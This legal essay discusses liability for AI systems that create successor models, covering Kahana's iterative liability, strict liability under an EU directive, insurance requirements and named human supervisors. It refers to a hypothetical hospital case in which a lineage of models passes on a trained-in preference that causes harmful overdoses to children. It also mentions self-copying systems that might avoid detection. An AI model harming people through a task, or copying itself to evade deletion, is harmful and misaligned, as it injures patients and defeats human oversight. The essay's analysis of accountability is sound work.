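In Stanford Law School's *The Case for Robot Personal Liability*, Eran Kahana proposes a rule he calls iterative liability for AI systems that build other AI systems. Each new version would be subject to the full set of legal standards, which would at first resemble the ordinary rules on injury that apply to people. The system or person that created a version would not necessarily be responsible for what that version did.

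Kahana's main argument is that an original creator cannot foresee everything that later versions might do, and that each version introduces more variables between the creator and the harm. In another post for Stanford Law School nearly eight years later, he compares the creator's foresight to the dot of light that slowly fades on an old television screen. He adds that making developers liable for the whole chain would discourage innovation. He thinks liability moves away from the original developer as the number of versions increases, but does not disappear.

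In a 2012 talk published by Stanford Law School as *Artificial Intelligence App Taxonomy and Iterative Liability*, Kahana divides AI applications into four levels. Those at the highest level can reprogram any part of their own behaviour and create other applications without human involvement. If one infringed a copyright, for example, an inquiry could begin with the original developer, who would escape liability only if the facts showed that the application had behaved "sufficiently independently". He later suggested scoring each application by its autonomy and its ability to produce new versions, because two applications at the same level may carry different risks.

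The originators in the hospital case might not benefit from this rule. Model 2 repeated a preference it had learned in training, which is hardly independent behaviour, and staff approved every training run. Kahana's argument fits better if Model 3 develops a new fault and nobody supervises it. Even then, the originators could have foreseen that an unsupervised lineage might produce some dangerous fault, even if they could not have foreseen this particular one.

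Kahana also uses the argument from foresight to reject strict liability for developers. But strict liability is meant to apply even when the manufacturer could not foresee the harm, so its supporters would want a further reason to make an exception for long lineages. Protecting innovation might be one, though injured people would then bear some of the cost of developing the technology.

A more practical objection is that Model 4 is not a legal person and owns nothing, so a judgment against it would leave the families unpaid. Kahana considers deleting an offending application, but doubts that this would always work against systems that can copy themselves and avoid detection. Deleting Model 4 might protect other children, but it would not pay for anyone's treatment. A court could sell a ship to pay a claim, but selling Model 4 might not raise much money because the model is known for harmful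 doses.

A legislature could answer this objection by requiring every model to carry insurance or hold assets before anyone could use it. The company would presumably have to provide the money, so the people behind the lineage would still pay. Without such a requirement, a company could avoid liability by letting its models build one another with as little supervision as possible. The European Union's directive allows, but does not require, member states to set up compensation schemes for people who cannot recover anything because nobody is liable or the liable firms are insolvent.

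Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Fluid Agency in AI Systems*, take nearly the opposite approach to uncertainty about causes. When reasonable records cannot separate people's contributions from an AI system's, they would replace the search for causes with strict or no-fault schemes covering whole enterprises or sectors. An enterprise would pay regardless of how many of its models had built one another. The families in the hospital case would not need such a scheme, because investigators could trace the fault, but it might help people harmed by a preference that had passed unnoticed through several models.

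### Naming a supervisor

Compensation rules take effect after someone is hurt. An article in the National Law Review proposes that firms also name a senior person, in advance, to answer for each highly autonomous AI system. The proposal is based on financial regulation, which requires broker-dealers to name the individuals who supervise their representatives and automated systems. If a trading algorithm malfunctions, the firm cannot avoid liability by blaming the software.

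The named supervisor would need the authority to pause the system and enough understanding to know when. The firm could also keep written procedures for monitoring the system and passing problems to human reviewers. The article suggests requiring documented human approval before a model modifies itself or builds its successor.

The hospital company's staff approved every run, so approval alone would not have prevented the overdoses. The requirement that the supervisor understand the system might have, because a person who had to answer for Model 2 would have had good reason to read the rule used to train it and would have found it harder to assume that somebody else had checked.

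The proposal concerns individual systems, so a lineage would also need a rule about succession. If one person answers for Model 3 and another for Model 4, each could treat an inherited fault as the other's problem. The company could avoid this by naming one person for the whole lineage, or by having Model 4's supervisor read the grading rule and then formally accept responsibility for what Model 3 passed on.

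A supervisor without enough time or authority might end up taking the blame for decisions they didn't make. Keeping a name on file makes it easy to know whom to ask, but whether that person deserves blame depends on what they knew and could control.

### Liability without blame

The families' claim under the directive is against the company. A court could award them everything they asked for without finding out what any of the originators knew, and its decision would neither blame nor clear the originators. A negligence judgment would be closer to a moral one, because the court would have to decide what a reasonable developer would have checked.

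Legislators can also have reasons for strict liability that are unrelated to what anyone deserves. The directive's recitals describe liability without fault as the only adequate way to share the risks of modern technology fairly. A company can insure itself and include the cost in its prices, while a family usually cannot prepare for a child's injury in that way. These reasons would apply even to a company whose staff had read every rule.

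Joint liability is a counterexample to one argument for dilution, that several parties cannot each bear full responsibility. It doesn't prove that blame works the same way, but anyone who thinks each new wrongdoer must reduce the others' blame needs a better reason than that the shares must add up to a fixed total.

Some limits on liability have no moral equivalent. Even if the originators had known that the rule was dangerous and hidden it, a claim over Model 1 could expire ten years after the company first sold it, though they would be just as much to blame after that. According to the recitals, the limit exists because products age and safety standards rise, so it would be unreasonable to keep manufacturers liable forever.
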